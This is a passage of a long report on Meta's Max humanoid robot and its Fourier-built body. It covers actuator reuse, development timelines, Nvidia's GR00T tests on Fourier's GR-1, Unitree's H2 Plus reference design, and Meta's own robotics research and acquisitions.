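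N1's frame is aluminium alloy and engineering plastic. It holds 23 actuators: six in each leg, five in each arm and one at the waist. The specification sheet (Fourier, 2025) lists an Intel laptop processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, a motion sensor, and a 475-watt-hour battery that weighs at most 3.2 kilograms. The torso also contains a power module, which distributes electricity, and a network switch, which carries commands from the computer to the joints. The head has no joints, and a camera is optional. N1 can run at 3.5 metres per second, but it has no hands as standard, so it cannot pick up objects.

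Comparing N1's joints with those of the other robots reveals more about Max than looking at N1 alone. Fourier's manuals list a torque limit and a speed limit for each joint, and two joints with the same limits very probably use the same actuator. By this test, GR-2 has seven types of actuator, the same number that RoboticsTomorrow reports.

Nineteen of the 23 joints that Fourier lists for N1 have limits within one percent of a GR-2 actuator type. Only the four strongest, which swing the thighs and bend the knees, appear to use new actuators. Twenty of GR-3's 31 body joints also match GR-2 types. Six more, in the ankles and waist, have the speed of a GR-2 type but twice the torque, as they would if two of the older actuators worked together through a linkage. The other five, in the hips and waist, seem to need a new actuator.

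So many close matches would be an odd coincidence, although the limits in the manuals may be software settings that two different motors could share. Fourier appears to build its humanoids from a set of about nine actuators, adding one or two when a new robot needs them. Each reused actuator saves the work of designing a gearbox, finding suppliers, writing motor software and testing for wear. The set probably already contained most of what Meta and Fourier needed for a robot between N1 and GR-3 in size.

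### Max beside GR-3

Max is 15 centimetres shorter than GR-3 and about a third lighter, so it cannot be a GR-3 with a different head. A GR-3 scaled down in proportion to Max's height would still weigh about 53 kilograms, five more than Max, and actuators don't shrink just because the frame does. Max probably uses smaller joints, perhaps those of N1, which is about 25 centimetres shorter than Max and nine kilograms lighter. According to Kuai Keji's report on Phoenix, the companies reworked the proportions, head, cameras and hands. Neither company has confirmed this, but the difference in size supports the part about proportions.

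Fourier already had most of what a robot needs to notice a person and react. Fourier's launch statement, *Meet GR-3* (2025), describes four microphones that locate a voice and filter out the robot's own speaker. The robot turns its head towards whoever is talking, while its camera recognises and follows their face. Its eyes are two small screens that blink and track the person. These functions match Meta's wish for a robot that hears people across a room and keeps eye contact.

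Meta's requirements went further in some respects. It wanted Max to recognise voices and gestures from several metres away. Fourier gives no hearing range for GR-3, and its launch statement mentions recognising faces but not gestures. Max also has a screen for facial expressions, while GR-3 has two screens for its eyes. A larger display can show doubt or attention more clearly, but it needs new animations, a new housing and probably a new place for the camera.

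Fourier's GR-3 has 31 pressure sensors, a feature Meta is not reported to have asked for. Fourier's *Robot Overview*, a newer manual, places them on the head and torso. They let the robot react to a pat with a blink or a gesture. This makes it more pleasant company but does little for safety, because a robot handing someone a cup is most likely to touch them with its hand or forearm. No published description of Max mentions touch sensors, so Meta may have left them out.

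It is less clear whether Fourier had already built Max's hands. Kuai Keji lists hands among the parts the companies added to Max, but these may be versions of the hands on GR-2 or GR-3. GR-3's hands have six degrees of freedom, or 12 as an option. GR-2's hands have 12, along with six touch-sensor arrays that let the robot sense force and adjust its grip. Even the 12-degree hands have little more than half of the 20 to 22 independent joints that the most advanced hands are converging on, which may be one reason the companies planned new hand mechanics for Max 2.

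The clearest internal change is the computer. GR-3 runs on an AMD processor of the kind found in small desktop machines, while Max has Nvidia's Jetson Thor. A new computer needs its own power supply, cooling and software drivers, but Fourier had already combined different computers in one robot. Fourier's *About GR-2* lists a main computer for movement and a smaller one for perception. The separate motion-control software that 钛媒体 reports for Max would fit the same arrangement, with Meta's models running separately from Fourier's balance control.

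GR-3's software is similarly divided, with fixed rules handling quick reactions such as a glance or a flinch and a large language model handling conversation. In principle Meta could have replaced the language model with Muse and kept the quick reactions, though nobody has reported whether it did.

### Three years, then three months

Fourier started its humanoid programme in 2019 and about three years later, in 2022 according to Lucia, had an early prototype that stood and walked untethered. It unveiled GR-1 on 6 July 2023. GR-2 followed nearly 15 months later, in late September 2024 according to *Spotlight*, which Nvidia wrote with Fourier's research team. N1 came next, and then GR-3 on 6 August 2025, a little over 10 months after GR-2.

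Max took about three months. The twelvefold difference between that and the first three years overstates how much faster it is to adapt a platform than to start from nothing. A team starting today would have better tools than Fourier had in 2019, especially for training balance in simulation, and could learn from N1's published drawings. Fourier also had to hire people and learn how to make humanoids during those first three years, and Meta sent its own staff to help with Max.

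The intervals between later generations are a closer comparison, but we can't tell from them how long each robot took to develop. N1 and GR-3 came out less than four months apart, so Fourier must have worked on them at the same time. A launch also comes later in a robot's development than a first demonstration. Before launching GR-3, Fourier had to write the manuals, prepare production and make the robot reliable enough for customers, while Max only had to work in front of Meta's employees.

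Testing accounts for much of the difference. In *China Unveils First Open-Source Humanoid Robot Fourier N1*, zhangxinyue (2025) reports for TMTPost that N1 completed more than 1,000 hours of outdoor trials, which included slopes, stairs and falls. One robot running eight hours a day, five days a week, would need 25 weeks for that, about twice as long as the whole Max project. Running a few robots in parallel would be faster, but hardly feasible while engineers were still changing their heads and hands. Earlier tests could cover any actuators Max shares with the older robots, but engineers would have needed to test its new parts and how it falls at its new weight.

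Three months is therefore quick, but not astonishing for a company that already had tested actuators, a familiar layout and working balance software. That speed is good evidence that Meta saved years by starting from another company's platform.

If work on Max began about three months before the August demonstration, it overlapped with the World AI Conference in Shanghai from 17 to 20 July. Fourier launched GRW there, a wheeled robot with two arms that can lift 16 kilograms, and showed GR Nano and a small walking robot, GR Mini, according to the financial news site JRJ (金融界), in *直击WAIC2026｜傅利叶“猫猫头”机器人家族等多款新品亮相* (2026). Since Fourier was also busy with these robots, Max can hardly have occupied all of the company's engineers, which again suggests a limited adaptation of existing robots.

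### A small company in a fast-growing market

Omdia ranked Fourier sixth in the world for humanoid shipments in 2025, but Lucia reports the ranking without shipment numbers. According to zhangxinyue, Fourier had delivered more than 100 GR-1s by April 2025, 21 months after the robot's launch. The market leader, AgiBot, shipped more than 8,600 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or about 330 a week. That figure comes from another research firm, IDC, as reported in Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026), so it is not directly comparable with Omdia's ranking. The market had also grown more than fivefold in a year, and Fourier's deliveries may have grown with it. Even so, Fourier is a much smaller manufacturer than AgiBot, which would matter if Meta ever wanted household robots in large numbers.

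Fourier's investors are more impressive than its shipments. IDG Capital backed it early. Prosperity7, a fund backed by the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined the 2022 round led by SoftBank and called it a record for a single round in Fourier's field. In January 2025, Fourier raised nearly 800 million yuan (about $110 million) in a round that brought in several investors with Shanghai state backing, according to Phoenix (凤凰网).

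Competitors are now trying to raise much more. Phoenix reports that Leju, another Chinese humanoid maker, applied in May 2026 for a stock market listing that would raise 2.6 billion yuan, and that Deep Robotics (云深处) is seeking about 2.5 billion. Fourier has become a joint-stock company, as a listing requires, but has not entered the supervised preparation that comes before an application. Meanwhile, private investors have become reluctant to fund robot companies that lack a major technical breakthrough.

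Fourier presented itself as a supplier of robot bodies long before Meta became involved. In the GR-2 brochure, Fourier describes its aim as "developing the most accessible embodied agent for AI" and lists support for outside developers' tools, including Nvidia's simulation software. Gu told zhangxinyue's publication that Fourier was releasing N1's drawings "so the community can build their own humanoid robots without starting from scratch". In July 2026 the company agreed on a partnership with GigaAI that looks much like the one Meta wanted. Fourier supplies the robots, core components and deployment tools, and GigaAI supplies the AI model that controls the robots' movements, according to Gasgoo's *Fourier, GigaAI Forge Strategic Partnership* (2026).

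Fourier also does some of the AI work itself. At the July conference it demonstrated GR-3 as a household helper that greeted visitors, fetched things and watched over the home. JRJ reported that when someone said "I'm thirsty", the robot worked out what the person needed, located it, planned a route and carried out the task. This was a staged demonstration in a mock home, so it doesn't show that GR-3 could do the same in an unfamiliar kitchen. Still, it was very close to what Meta wants Muse to do with Max, which Fourier was building at about the same time.

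## How Nvidia has used robots made by Fourier and Unitree

Nvidia put its AI on a Fourier robot more than a year before Meta did. In 2024 it named Fourier among its partners in Project GR00T, as Lucia notes, and in March 2025 it published *GR00T N1*, with results from Fourier's GR-1. This arrangement is the closest precedent for Max, because an American company supplied the AI and the computing while a Chinese company supplied the body. Unlike Meta, Nvidia has published detailed results, including how often the robot succeeded in moving an object from a tray to a plate.

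### From a picture to joint commands

Suppose an operator tells GR-1 to pick up an apple and place it in a basket. The software shrinks the picture from the head camera to 224 by 224 pixels, and an image encoder turns it into 64 lists of numbers that describe the scene. The vision-language model combines these with the words of the instruction. Nvidia uses the output of the model's 12th layer instead of its last because the software ran faster that way and the robot succeeded more often.

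The network that generates movements receives this output together with the robot's current joint positions. It starts with a batch of 16 random commands and corrects the whole batch in four steps, each of which has the form

$$A_{\text{new}} = A + \tfrac{1}{4}\,V(A, \phi, q).$$

Here $A$ is the batch of commands, $\phi$ is the output of the vision-language model and $q$ is the set of joint positions. $V$ is the network's estimate of the change that would turn the random commands into the ones a skilled operator would give. If the random command for the elbow is 20 degrees and the right one is 60, a perfect $V$ is 40, and the command moves to 30, 40, 50 and finally 60 degrees. The network learns to estimate this change from recorded commands that Nvidia has mixed with random noise.

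The random start helps because there is often more than one good movement. For example, a hand can reach around a bottle on the left or the right. A network that learned the average of the two would steer the hand into the bottle, but one that starts from random commands can produce either movement.

### Eighty-eight hours of GR-1, and how Nvidia stretched them

To record GR-1 at work, operators wore wrist trackers and gloves that tracked their finger movements. Software converted their movements into robot commands 20 times a second while the head camera filmed. This method, called teleoperation, produces one hour of data for each hour of work, and Nvidia collected only 88 hours of this data for the model's general training.

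The full training set came to about 8,400 hours, and nearly a third of it showed Fourier's GR-1. Most of the GR-1 data was simulation (1,740 hours) or AI-generated video (830 hours), and only about one percent of the full set showed a real GR-1. Other real robots supplied 3,200 hours, almost 2,000 of them from machines made by AgiBot, another Chinese company. Another 2,500 hours were first-person videos of people cooking, assembling things and using tools.

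Nvidia used simulation to produce more demonstrations from a few dozen human ones. Software cut each demonstration into segments, shifted the segments to fit new object positions, replayed them in a simulator and kept only the successful attempts. To generate video, Nvidia trained an existing video model on its GR-1 recordings and used it to produce clips of the robot following new instructions. Each second of video took two minutes to generate on a data-centre graphics card.

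Videos contain no joint commands, so Nvidia had to infer substitutes. For the generated clips, a separate network used two frames to estimate the commands that would have moved GR-1 from one to the other. For videos of people, another network compressed the change between two frames into a short code with enough information to reconstruct the later frame. Nvidia then treated these codes as commands for another kind of robot. The codes are similar when a person and a robot both move the right arm to the left, so footage of a cook can help train GR-1.

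### The tests on GR-1

Nvidia first ran two tests without giving the model extra training. In one, GR-1 had to put an object on a low shelf. The object lay to the left of its left hand, so it had to pass it to its right hand first. It scored 11.5 out of 15, with three trials for each of five objects. In the other test, it had to put unfamiliar objects into an unfamiliar container, and it scored 11 out of 15. Nvidia counted a correct grasp without a correct placement as half a success.

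For the main experiment, operators recorded between 15 minutes and three hours of demonstrations for each of 13 tasks. Nvidia trained GR00T N1 further on these recordings, once with all of them and once with a tenth. It compared the model with Diffusion Policy, an established method that also turns random commands into useful ones. Diffusion Policy learned only from the demonstrations, without the 8,400 hours of general training. GR-1 attempted each task ten times, except packing machine parts, which it tried five times. The scores again include partial credit.

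| Tasks | Diffusion Policy, a tenth of the data | GR00T N1, a tenth of the data | Diffusion Policy, all data | GR00T N1, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects between trays, plates, pans and baskets (5) | 3.0% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 82.0% |
| Putting objects in a drawer, cabinet or chest and closing it (3) | 14.3% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 70.9% |
| Packing parts, pouring from a mesh cup, passing a cylinder between hands (3) | 6.7% | 31.0% | 61.0% | 70.0% |
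| Two robots working together (2) | 27.5% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 82.5% |
| Average of all 13 | 10.2% | 42.6% | 46.4% | 76.8% |

General training clearly helped GR00T N1, which did almost as well with at most 18 minutes of recordings per task as Diffusion Policy did with up to three hours. This is probably the paper's most useful result for a company with a new robot body, because demonstrations on that body are the only training data the company can't download.

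The figures for single tasks are much less reliable than the averages, which are based on more than a hundred trials. A robot that succeeds in eight of ten trials could have a true success rate anywhere from about 45 to 97 percent. Chance probably explains why the model scored 86.6 percent on the cabinet task with a tenth of the data and only 69.7 percent with all of it.

GR-1 did worse with unfamiliar objects, even in simple tasks. Its score for moving objects between containers fell from 92 percent with objects from the demonstrations to 72 percent with new ones, and its score for moving them from a plate to a bowl fell from 100 to 40 percent.

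The extra training could also erase a skill. Beforehand, the model could make GR-1 pick up an apple on its left, pass it to its right hand and put it in a basket, though with jerky movements. The demonstrations for that task used only the right hand, and after training on them the model could no longer do the handover. An engineer who taught Max to load a dishwasher would have to check that it could still set the table.

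### Teaching GR-1 from video

Two later projects by Nvidia and university researchers used GR-1 to reduce the need for teleoperation. *DreamGen* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) did this with generated video. The researchers trained a video model on 2,884 recordings of GR-1 only picking things up and putting them down. When given a starting picture and an instruction such as "water the flowers", the model produced clips of the robot doing so. The researchers estimated the joint commands for these clips and used 50 clips per action to train GR00T N1 to carry out 14 actions that no operator had demonstrated on the robot.

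GR-1's average success rate on these actions was 43.2 percent, compared with 11.2 percent when its model had learned only from the original recordings. Rates ranged from 95 percent for watering flowers to 20 percent for ironing a shirt and 10 percent for closing a lunchbox. In unfamiliar surroundings the average was 28.5 percent, against zero without the generated clips. It is impressive that the robot did things nobody had shown it, but few people would want a household robot that fails so often at simple tasks.

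*FLARE* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained the movement network to predict both the commands and a compact description of what the camera would see after the movement. With 100 demonstrations per task, GR-1 succeeded in up to 95.1 percent of trials on four tabletop tasks, and the method's average success rate was 14 points higher than that of the same kind of model without the prediction. When a can stood close to the robot's hand, the ordinary model often knocked it over, while the new one moved the hand around or above it.

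The model can also learn to predict what comes next directly from videos of people, because this requires no joint commands. The researchers chose five objects that required unfamiliar grips, used a head-mounted camera to film people handling each one 150 times, and added ten robot demonstrations per object. GR-1 then succeeded 80 percent of the time, about twice as often as without the videos.

Nvidia built both techniques into its next model. Nvidia's *GR00T N1.5* (2025) reports a test in which an operator told GR-1 which of two pieces of fruit to put on a plate. The older model almost always put some fruit on the plate, but it chose the right one only 46.6 percent of the time, no better than chance. The new model chose correctly 93.3 percent of the time and completed the task in 83 percent of trials. The older model's result is a reason to be cautious about demonstrations in general, because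 a robot that moves the only apple on the table may not have used the instruction at all.

### Newer models, mostly on other bodies

Nvidia also adapted the new model to G1, a humanoid made by Fourier's rival Unitree. After training on 1,000 teleoperated demonstrations on G1, the model put the requested fruit on the plate 98.8 percent of the time, and succeeded 84.2 percent of the time with five unfamiliar objects, such as a bag of crisps and a bar of soap. The fruit had appeared in the earlier GR-1 recordings, so some of what the model had learned with Fourier's robot was probably useful on Unitree's. The 1,000 demonstrations also give a rough idea of how much new data was needed to switch robots at the time, at least for one simple task.

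*GR00T N1.6* (2025), published that December, describes real-world tests on pairs of YAM robot arms, on AgiBot's Genie-1 and on G1, but none on GR-1. The tasks were longer and needed more dexterity. Nvidia acknowledged that following varied instructions and handling unfamiliar tasks remained difficult. Nvidia (2026) released the next version in April under a licence that permits commercial use. According to Nvidia's developer forum, that version was still trained partly on data from a simulated GR-1.

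Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 at a robotics conference in Texas on 9 November 2026 (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). The model predicts future camera images and movements together, so it can learn from ordinary video on a much larger scale. According to Yi Yuqin (2026), in *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？*, an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, Nvidia used 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 160 times as much as for GR00T N1. On 50 tasks that the test robot had never done, GR00T 2 succeeded 40 percent of the time without any demonstration and 95 percent of the time after five demonstrations per task, less than three minutes of data.

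In another experiment, a YAM arm assembled a toy truck in 60 percent of trials after learning the task only from people using a handheld gripper. A new robot still needs some general recordings of its own movements before it can learn this way, but it needs far fewer for each new task than GR-1 did in 2025.

General-purpose AI models have also begun to control robots directly. According to Yi, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a set of two-armed tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8 percent on another test, RoboLab-120. But GPT-6 Astra took 18.56 seconds to produce each response, while a fast version of GR00T 2 takes about an eighth of a second. That delay is acceptable when picking up a cup from a counter but too long when a child runs past the robot. Meta's Muse models are also general-purpose, and these results suggest that such a model could plan a household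 task while a faster one moves the arms.

Liang (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Berlin keynote highlights AI scaling challenges in Europe* that a robot demonstration at Nvidia's Berlin event in October 2026 exposed weaknesses in motion control, stability and understanding of instructions.

### What GR-1's record meant for Meta

Nvidia's experiments are solid evidence that another company's AI can control a Fourier robot. Over several projects in 2025, human operators recorded thousands of demonstrations on Fourier's GR-1, and Nvidia's models then controlled its arms and hands, succeeding more than 80 percent of the time on some tasks. *GR00T N1* thanks six Fourier staff, including Gu Jie, for supporting and maintaining the robots. When Meta's engineers arrived in Shanghai, the people they dealt with probably already knew what an AI laboratory needs from a robot.

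In *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Based Dexterous Manipulation on Humanoids* (2025), other researchers used a different method to control GR-1. Their model learned hand skills by trial and error in Nvidia's Isaac Gym simulator and then ran on the real robot. They used Fourier's own hands for most experiments and another manufacturer's for some. The ability to change hands would have appealed to Meta, which wanted different ones on Max.

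Meta's models might still not work on Max straight away. Max's body differs from GR-1's, so Meta would need its own recordings. Nvidia also had years of experience in robot simulation and could use 50,000 hours of graphics-card time for GR00T N1's general training. Meta can easily afford that much computing, but it would need longer to gain similar experience.

The experiments also fall well short of housework. GR-1 stood at a table and did not have to walk between rooms. Chores consist of many steps, and errors accumulate. If a robot succeeds at each step 76.8 percent of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it completes a five-step chore about 27 percent of the time. Even at 95 percent per step, it would finish a 20-step chore only 36 percent of the time. Recovering from mistakes would improve these figures a great deal, but a robot cannot undo some mistakes, such as dropping a glass.

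This record also casts doubt on Lucia's argument that Fourier's ties to Nvidia helped it win Meta's work. Those ties were close in the first half of 2025, but by December Nvidia was reporting tests on other companies' robots. In June 2026, at about the time work on Max probably began, Nvidia chose a Unitree humanoid body to recommend to researchers everywhere. If Meta had wanted the body with Nvidia's strongest support, Unitree would have been the obvious partner, so it is hard to see Fourier's experience with GR00T as a reason to prefer Fourier.

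### The H2 Plus

On 1 June, Nvidia and Unitree announced the H2 Plus, a reference design, meaning a complete published design that other developers can buy or build on (Nvidia, 2026). It combines the body of Unitree's H2 humanoid with two five-fingered hands made by Sharpa and uses Nvidia's Jetson Thor as the onboard computer.

Each hand is among the most advanced available, with touch sensors and 22 degrees of freedom, compared with six or 12 in each hand of Fourier's humanoids. The two hands account for 44 of the robot's 75 degrees of freedom. Each arm can carry seven kilograms continuously and 15 briefly. A two-lens camera in the head covers 140 degrees horizontally, and cameras in the wrists capture what the hands block from its view.

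The battery holds 972 watt-hours and lasts about three hours. At its maximum of 130 watts, the Jetson Thor computer alone would use two-fifths of that energy in three hours, so running a larger AI model on the robot may shorten the time it can work on one charge.

Nvidia provides software for each step in turning a demonstration into a working skill. Its developer guide describes a tool for recording teleoperation, the GR00T model with scripts for training it further, a simulator for testing the trained model, and software for running it on Jetson Thor. A laboratory can use any or all of these, and it keeps control of its own recordings.

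The robot is for researchers rather than households. Its first users were to include the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), ETH Zurich, Stanford and the University of California, San Diego, and Unitree was to begin selling it in late 2026. Three of the four are American, so American restrictions on Unitree and other foreign robot makers may affect who can get one. Unitree (2026) says the design addresses a fragmented process in which a team has to combine hardware, data collection, simulation and training before it can begin its research.

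### A shared design and a custom prototype

Liu and Tao present the H2 Plus and Max as examples of American AI companies working with Chinese robot makers. Both robots combine a Chinese body with a Jetson Thor, but they serve different purposes.

| | H2 Plus | Max |
|---|---|---|
| Height and weight | About 1.8 m, 68 kg | About 1.5 m, 48 kg |
| Hands | 22 degrees of freedom each, with touch sensors | Five fingers, no published figure |
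| Face | No display among the published features | A screen that shows expressions |
| Users | Research laboratories | Meta's own staff |
| Design | Published | Known mainly from unnamed sources |
| AI | GR00T, or the user's own models | Intended for Muse |

A reference design becomes more valuable as more people use it. If Stanford and ETH Zurich own the same robot, a model trained at one has a good chance of working at the other, because the hands, cameras and joints match. The two labs can also pool their demonstrations and check each other's reported improvements in success rate. When a cable wears out or a joint overheats, another user has usually had the same problem.

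Meta gets none of this from Max and has to pay for every demonstration made on it. Max's design is also still changing, with new hands planned for Max 2, whereas Nvidia has good reason to leave the H2 Plus unchanged while researchers are collecting data on it.

In return, Meta could choose the body it wanted. A household robot has to be smaller than a research machine, for example. If the H2 Plus fell over, it would release about 600 joules, 70 percent more than Max. Meta also wanted Max to show when it was listening or unsure, and the H2 Plus has microphones and speakers but no published way to do this. Meta would have had to replace the H2 Plus's head, rearrange its cameras and make it shorter, which would have made it a custom prototype anyway.

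The H2 Plus would also have come too late, since Unitree planned to sell it months after Meta showed Max to its employees in August. Meta could have started with an ordinary Unitree G1 and may well have considered one, but nobody has reported whether it did.

Nvidia's business also gives it different reasons for working with robot makers. It sells computers and provides software for other companies' robots (Rojas, 2026, *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*), so it gains when many manufacturers use its products and loses little if one of them fails. In October 2026 it added a second reference humanoid, the Agile ONE SN from Agile Robots in Munich. According to 凤凰网, this robot is 1.4 metres tall, weighs 40 kilograms and has 20 degrees of freedom in each hand.

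That is close to Max in size and also runs on Jetson Thor. Agile Robots plans to sell it from early 2027, too late for Max but possibly in time for a successor. Each arm carries only three kilograms, no more than a Fourier arm, and Meta would have to add the face and the long-range hearing. Still, a European company would then be offering a small humanoid body for other developers' AI, giving Meta an alternative to Shanghai's Fourier that it lacked when it began work on Max.

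## What Meta had of its own in AI and robotics

More than a year before it built Max, Meta intended to put its AI into other companies' robots. In February 2025 Andrew Bosworth, its chief technology officer, sent an internal memo announcing a new robotics group within Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses. The group would develop "consumer humanoid robots with a goal of maximizing Llama's platform capabilities", Paul and Varghese reported for Reuters. Llama was Meta's main family of AI models before Muse.

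*Meta plans major investment into AI-powered humanoid robots* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by The Edge Malaysia, cites people with knowledge of Meta's plan. Meta would build some of its own hardware and focus on household chores at first. Its larger aim was to supply AI, sensors and software for robots that other companies would make and sell, much as Google supplies Android and Qualcomm supplies chips to phone makers. It did not plan to sell a robot under its own name, at least initially. It would buy off-the-shelf components and start working with existing manufacturers as soon as it could.

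By this account, Meta planned from the start to go to a company like Fourier. It needed prototypes because it could hardly sell other companies a robotics platform it had never run on a robot. Google similarly had HTC, Samsung and LG build its early Nexus phones.

Bosworth wrote that Meta's existing technology would help, citing hand tracking, low-bandwidth computing and always-on sensors. Hand tracking is probably the most useful of these, since a headset that tracks its wearer's fingers can also record how that person folds a towel. Meta also planned tools for robot safety. Bloomberg's examples of the risks were a person's hand getting caught in an actuator and a robot running out of power mid-task.

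### The glass of water

In September 2025, Bosworth told the journalist Alex Heath that "the bottleneck is the software" (Heath, 2025, *Humanoid robots are Meta's next 'AR-size bet'*). He picked up Heath's glass of water to show why. Robots can stand, run and do flips because the ground is stable, he said, but a robot that reached for the glass would probably crush it or spill the water.

A little arithmetic shows the difficulty. If two fingers press on opposite sides of the glass, friction has to carry its weight, so each finger must push with at least

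$$F = \frac{m\,g}{2\mu}.$$

Here $m$ is the mass of the glass, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between finger and glass. A half-kilogram glass with a coefficient of 0.4 needs a force of about 6 newtons. If condensation halves the friction, the force needed doubles to 12 newtons, and a robot that still presses with 6 will drop the glass. A camera cannot measure friction directly. People feel the first slight slip and tighten their grip almost at once.

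Bosworth told Heath that this "sensor loop doesn't exist" for a humanoid that has to fetch keys from a jeans pocket, and that Meta would have to build the data set itself. He said he could see how Tesla's cars collect enough data to learn driving, but not how Tesla would collect enough for its robots.

The devices Meta already sells may give it training data for robots. Bloomberg reported that Meta's executives believed data from its augmented and virtual reality products could speed up progress in robotics. Nvidia's results with GR00T 2, which learned from first-person video, suggest that this kind of data helps, and smart glasses record it from near the wearer's eyes. But nobody has reported how much of this footage Meta has used for robots, and many customers would object to having their kitchens filmed for that purpose.

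Bosworth's view of hardware was convenient for a company that wanted to sell software. He also told Heath that a robot did not need elaborate hands with 23 degrees of freedom each. With that attitude, Meta could accept Fourier's hands, which have six or 12 degrees of freedom. But the plans for Max 2 include new mechanics for more precise handling, so Fourier's hands may have limited Meta more than he expected.

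### How V-JEPA 2 plans a movement

Meta's research laboratories had worked on robot control before Bosworth's group existed. Their best-documented recent result is V-JEPA 2, a world model that predicts what will happen next, including what will happen if a robot moves in a certain way. Meta's *Introducing the V-JEPA 2 world model and new benchmarks for physical reasoning* (2025) presents it as a step towards AI agents that can operate in the physical world.

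Training starts with internet videos and no robot. A network called the encoder turns each video into lists of numbers that describe it. The training software hides parts of the video, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the numbers for the hidden parts from those for the visible ones. It does not have to reproduce the picture. This saves effort because predicting that a tilted glass will spill water does not require predicting the exact pattern of ripples.

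The method would fail if the encoder gave every video the same numbers, because the predictor would always be right without learning anything. To prevent this, the researchers take the correct answers from a second copy of the encoder, which changes only slowly and which training does not adjust directly. In practice, this keeps the descriptions informative.

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes V-JEPA 2-AC, a version that its developers trained further on less than 62 hours of video from Droid, a public collection of robot-arm recordings. The recordings needed no labels identifying the arm's task or indicating whether it succeeded. The predictor learned from them how the description of a scene changes when the arm makes a particular movement.

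To use the model, someone gives the robot a picture of the result they want, such as the cup standing on a plate. The encoder turns this picture into a description $z_{\text{goal}}$ and the current camera image into a description $z$. The planner then looks for the movement $a$ whose predicted result is closest to the goal:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \,\lVert P(z, a) - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert_1$$

$P$ is the predictor, and the double bars mean the planner adds up the differences between the two lists of numbers. Suppose the description had only two numbers, the gripper's sideways position and its height in centimetres. The gripper is at (0, 20) and the goal is (10, 5), a total difference of 25. Moving five centimetres either sideways or down would leave a difference of 20. A diagonal movement of the same length, four centimetres sideways and three down, would leave 18. The planner would choose the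 diagonal, try variations on it and keep the best. The robot then makes that movement, takes a new picture and plans again. Real descriptions contain far more numbers, and none of them has such a simple meaning.

*V-JEPA 2* reports that Franka arms, a common type of research robot, picked up and placed objects this way in two laboratories, although the researchers had collected no data from the robots there. That is attractive for a company that wants to supply many robot makers, because each new customer would otherwise have to record a lot of demonstrations. GR00T N1 needed far more robot data than V-JEPA 2, but it also had to control two arms and follow instructions in words.

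The result is less informative about Max. The Droid recordings also came from Franka arms, so the test involved an unfamiliar room but a familiar type of robot. The arms had fixed bases and simple grippers, so the model didn't have to handle balance or coordinate fingers. For longer tasks, the researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, such as the gripper around the cup and the cup in the air, which nobody would do at home. The planner also has to test many possible movements before making one, whereas GR00T generates a batch of commands directly.

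Learning from pictures alone creates another difficulty. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026), which compares V-JEPA 2-AC's movements with physics simulations, notes that the model has no explicit physical constraints. The model learns what usually happens from how things look, but a full cup and an empty one can look identical with their lids on, and the arm has to lift them differently.

*V-JEPA Policy* (2026) continues research on the approach by building robot-control models on V-JEPA's predicted descriptions of a scene. But Meta had released V-JEPA 2 publicly, so competitors could use it too. Yann LeCun, the senior scientist behind the approach, also left the company at the end of 2025. V-JEPA 2 is good evidence that Meta could do serious robot research, but weaker evidence that it was ahead of Nvidia or Figure by the time it built Max.

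### Touch sensors and help for disabled people

Meta's researchers had studied touch for longer. In 2020 they published the design of DIGIT, a fingertip with a soft gel surface and a small camera behind it. When the fingertip presses on something, the gel deforms and the camera films the change, so software can estimate the shape of the contact and detect slipping. In 2024 Meta announced a more sensitive successor, Digit 360. Meta worked with the American sensor maker GelSight on manufacturing, and with Wonik Robotics, a South Korean maker of robot hands, on a hand with touch sensors.

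A sensor like this could help a robot detect that its grip on the wet glass was failing. If Meta left touch sensors out of Max, it may have done so partly because soft gel wears out, or because it had no time to fit new sensors in three months.

Meta's *Reimagining Independence*, published in July 2026, describes how the University of Pittsburgh uses Meta's vision models in robots that assist disabled people. One model, SAM, can outline an object in a picture, which helps a robot find a cup on a crowded table. SAM works with whatever robot the university has, and here too the robot came from someone other than Meta.

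### The purchase of Assured Robot Intelligence

On 1 May 2026, about a month before work on Max probably began, Meta bought Assured Robot Intelligence (ARI), a robotics AI startup. Neither side disclosed the price. ARI was building robot foundation models for physical work such as household chores, according to TechCrunch's *Meta buys robotics startup to bolster its humanoid AI ambitions*, and had raised seed money from AIX Ventures.

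Lerrel Pinto and Xiaolong Wang founded Assured Robot Intelligence (ARI). Pinto had taught at New York University and co-founded the humanoid maker Fauna Robotics. Wang had worked at Nvidia and was an associate professor at the University of California, San Diego. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to accelerate humanoid robot push* reports that ARI's whole staff moved to Meta with them. Wang wrote at the time that ARI's customer projects had convinced the company that humanoids were the best form for a general-purpose robot, and that such a robot should learn directly from human experience.

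That belief suits Meta, which has glasses that film what people see and do and a video model that can learn from the footage. The belief may also be one reason Max has human-like hands, which make recordings of people more useful.

Bloomberg's *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026) reports that Meta's statement about buying Assured Robot Intelligence (ARI) emphasised robots that understand and predict people's behaviour. This is close to what Meta wanted from Max. ICTbusiness' *Meta Acquires Startup Assured Robot Intelligence* adds that Meta also valued ARI's knowledge of whole-body control. This coordinates a humanoid's arms, torso and legs so that it can lean to reach a high shelf without falling over, which the robot arms controlled by V-JEPA 2 never had to do.

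SiliconANGLE's *Meta acquires robot software startup Assured Robot Intelligence* (2026) suggests another motive. Wang's team had developed a system that shows an operator the view from a robot's cameras through a virtual reality headset and turns the cameras when the operator turns their head. SiliconANGLE speculates that people might one day control a humanoid through Meta's smart glasses and the gesture-controlled wristband that comes with them. The system seems more immediately useful for collecting training data, because an operator with a good view makes fewer mistakes and records more usable demonstrations per hour.

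In March, Amazon bought the humanoid maker Fauna, which Pinto had left in 2025. Meta could surely have afforded a similar purchase. Instead, it bought an AI company and worked with an outside company on the body, which suggests that it cared more about owning the software than the hardware.

### How the AI laboratory and Robotics Studio divide the work

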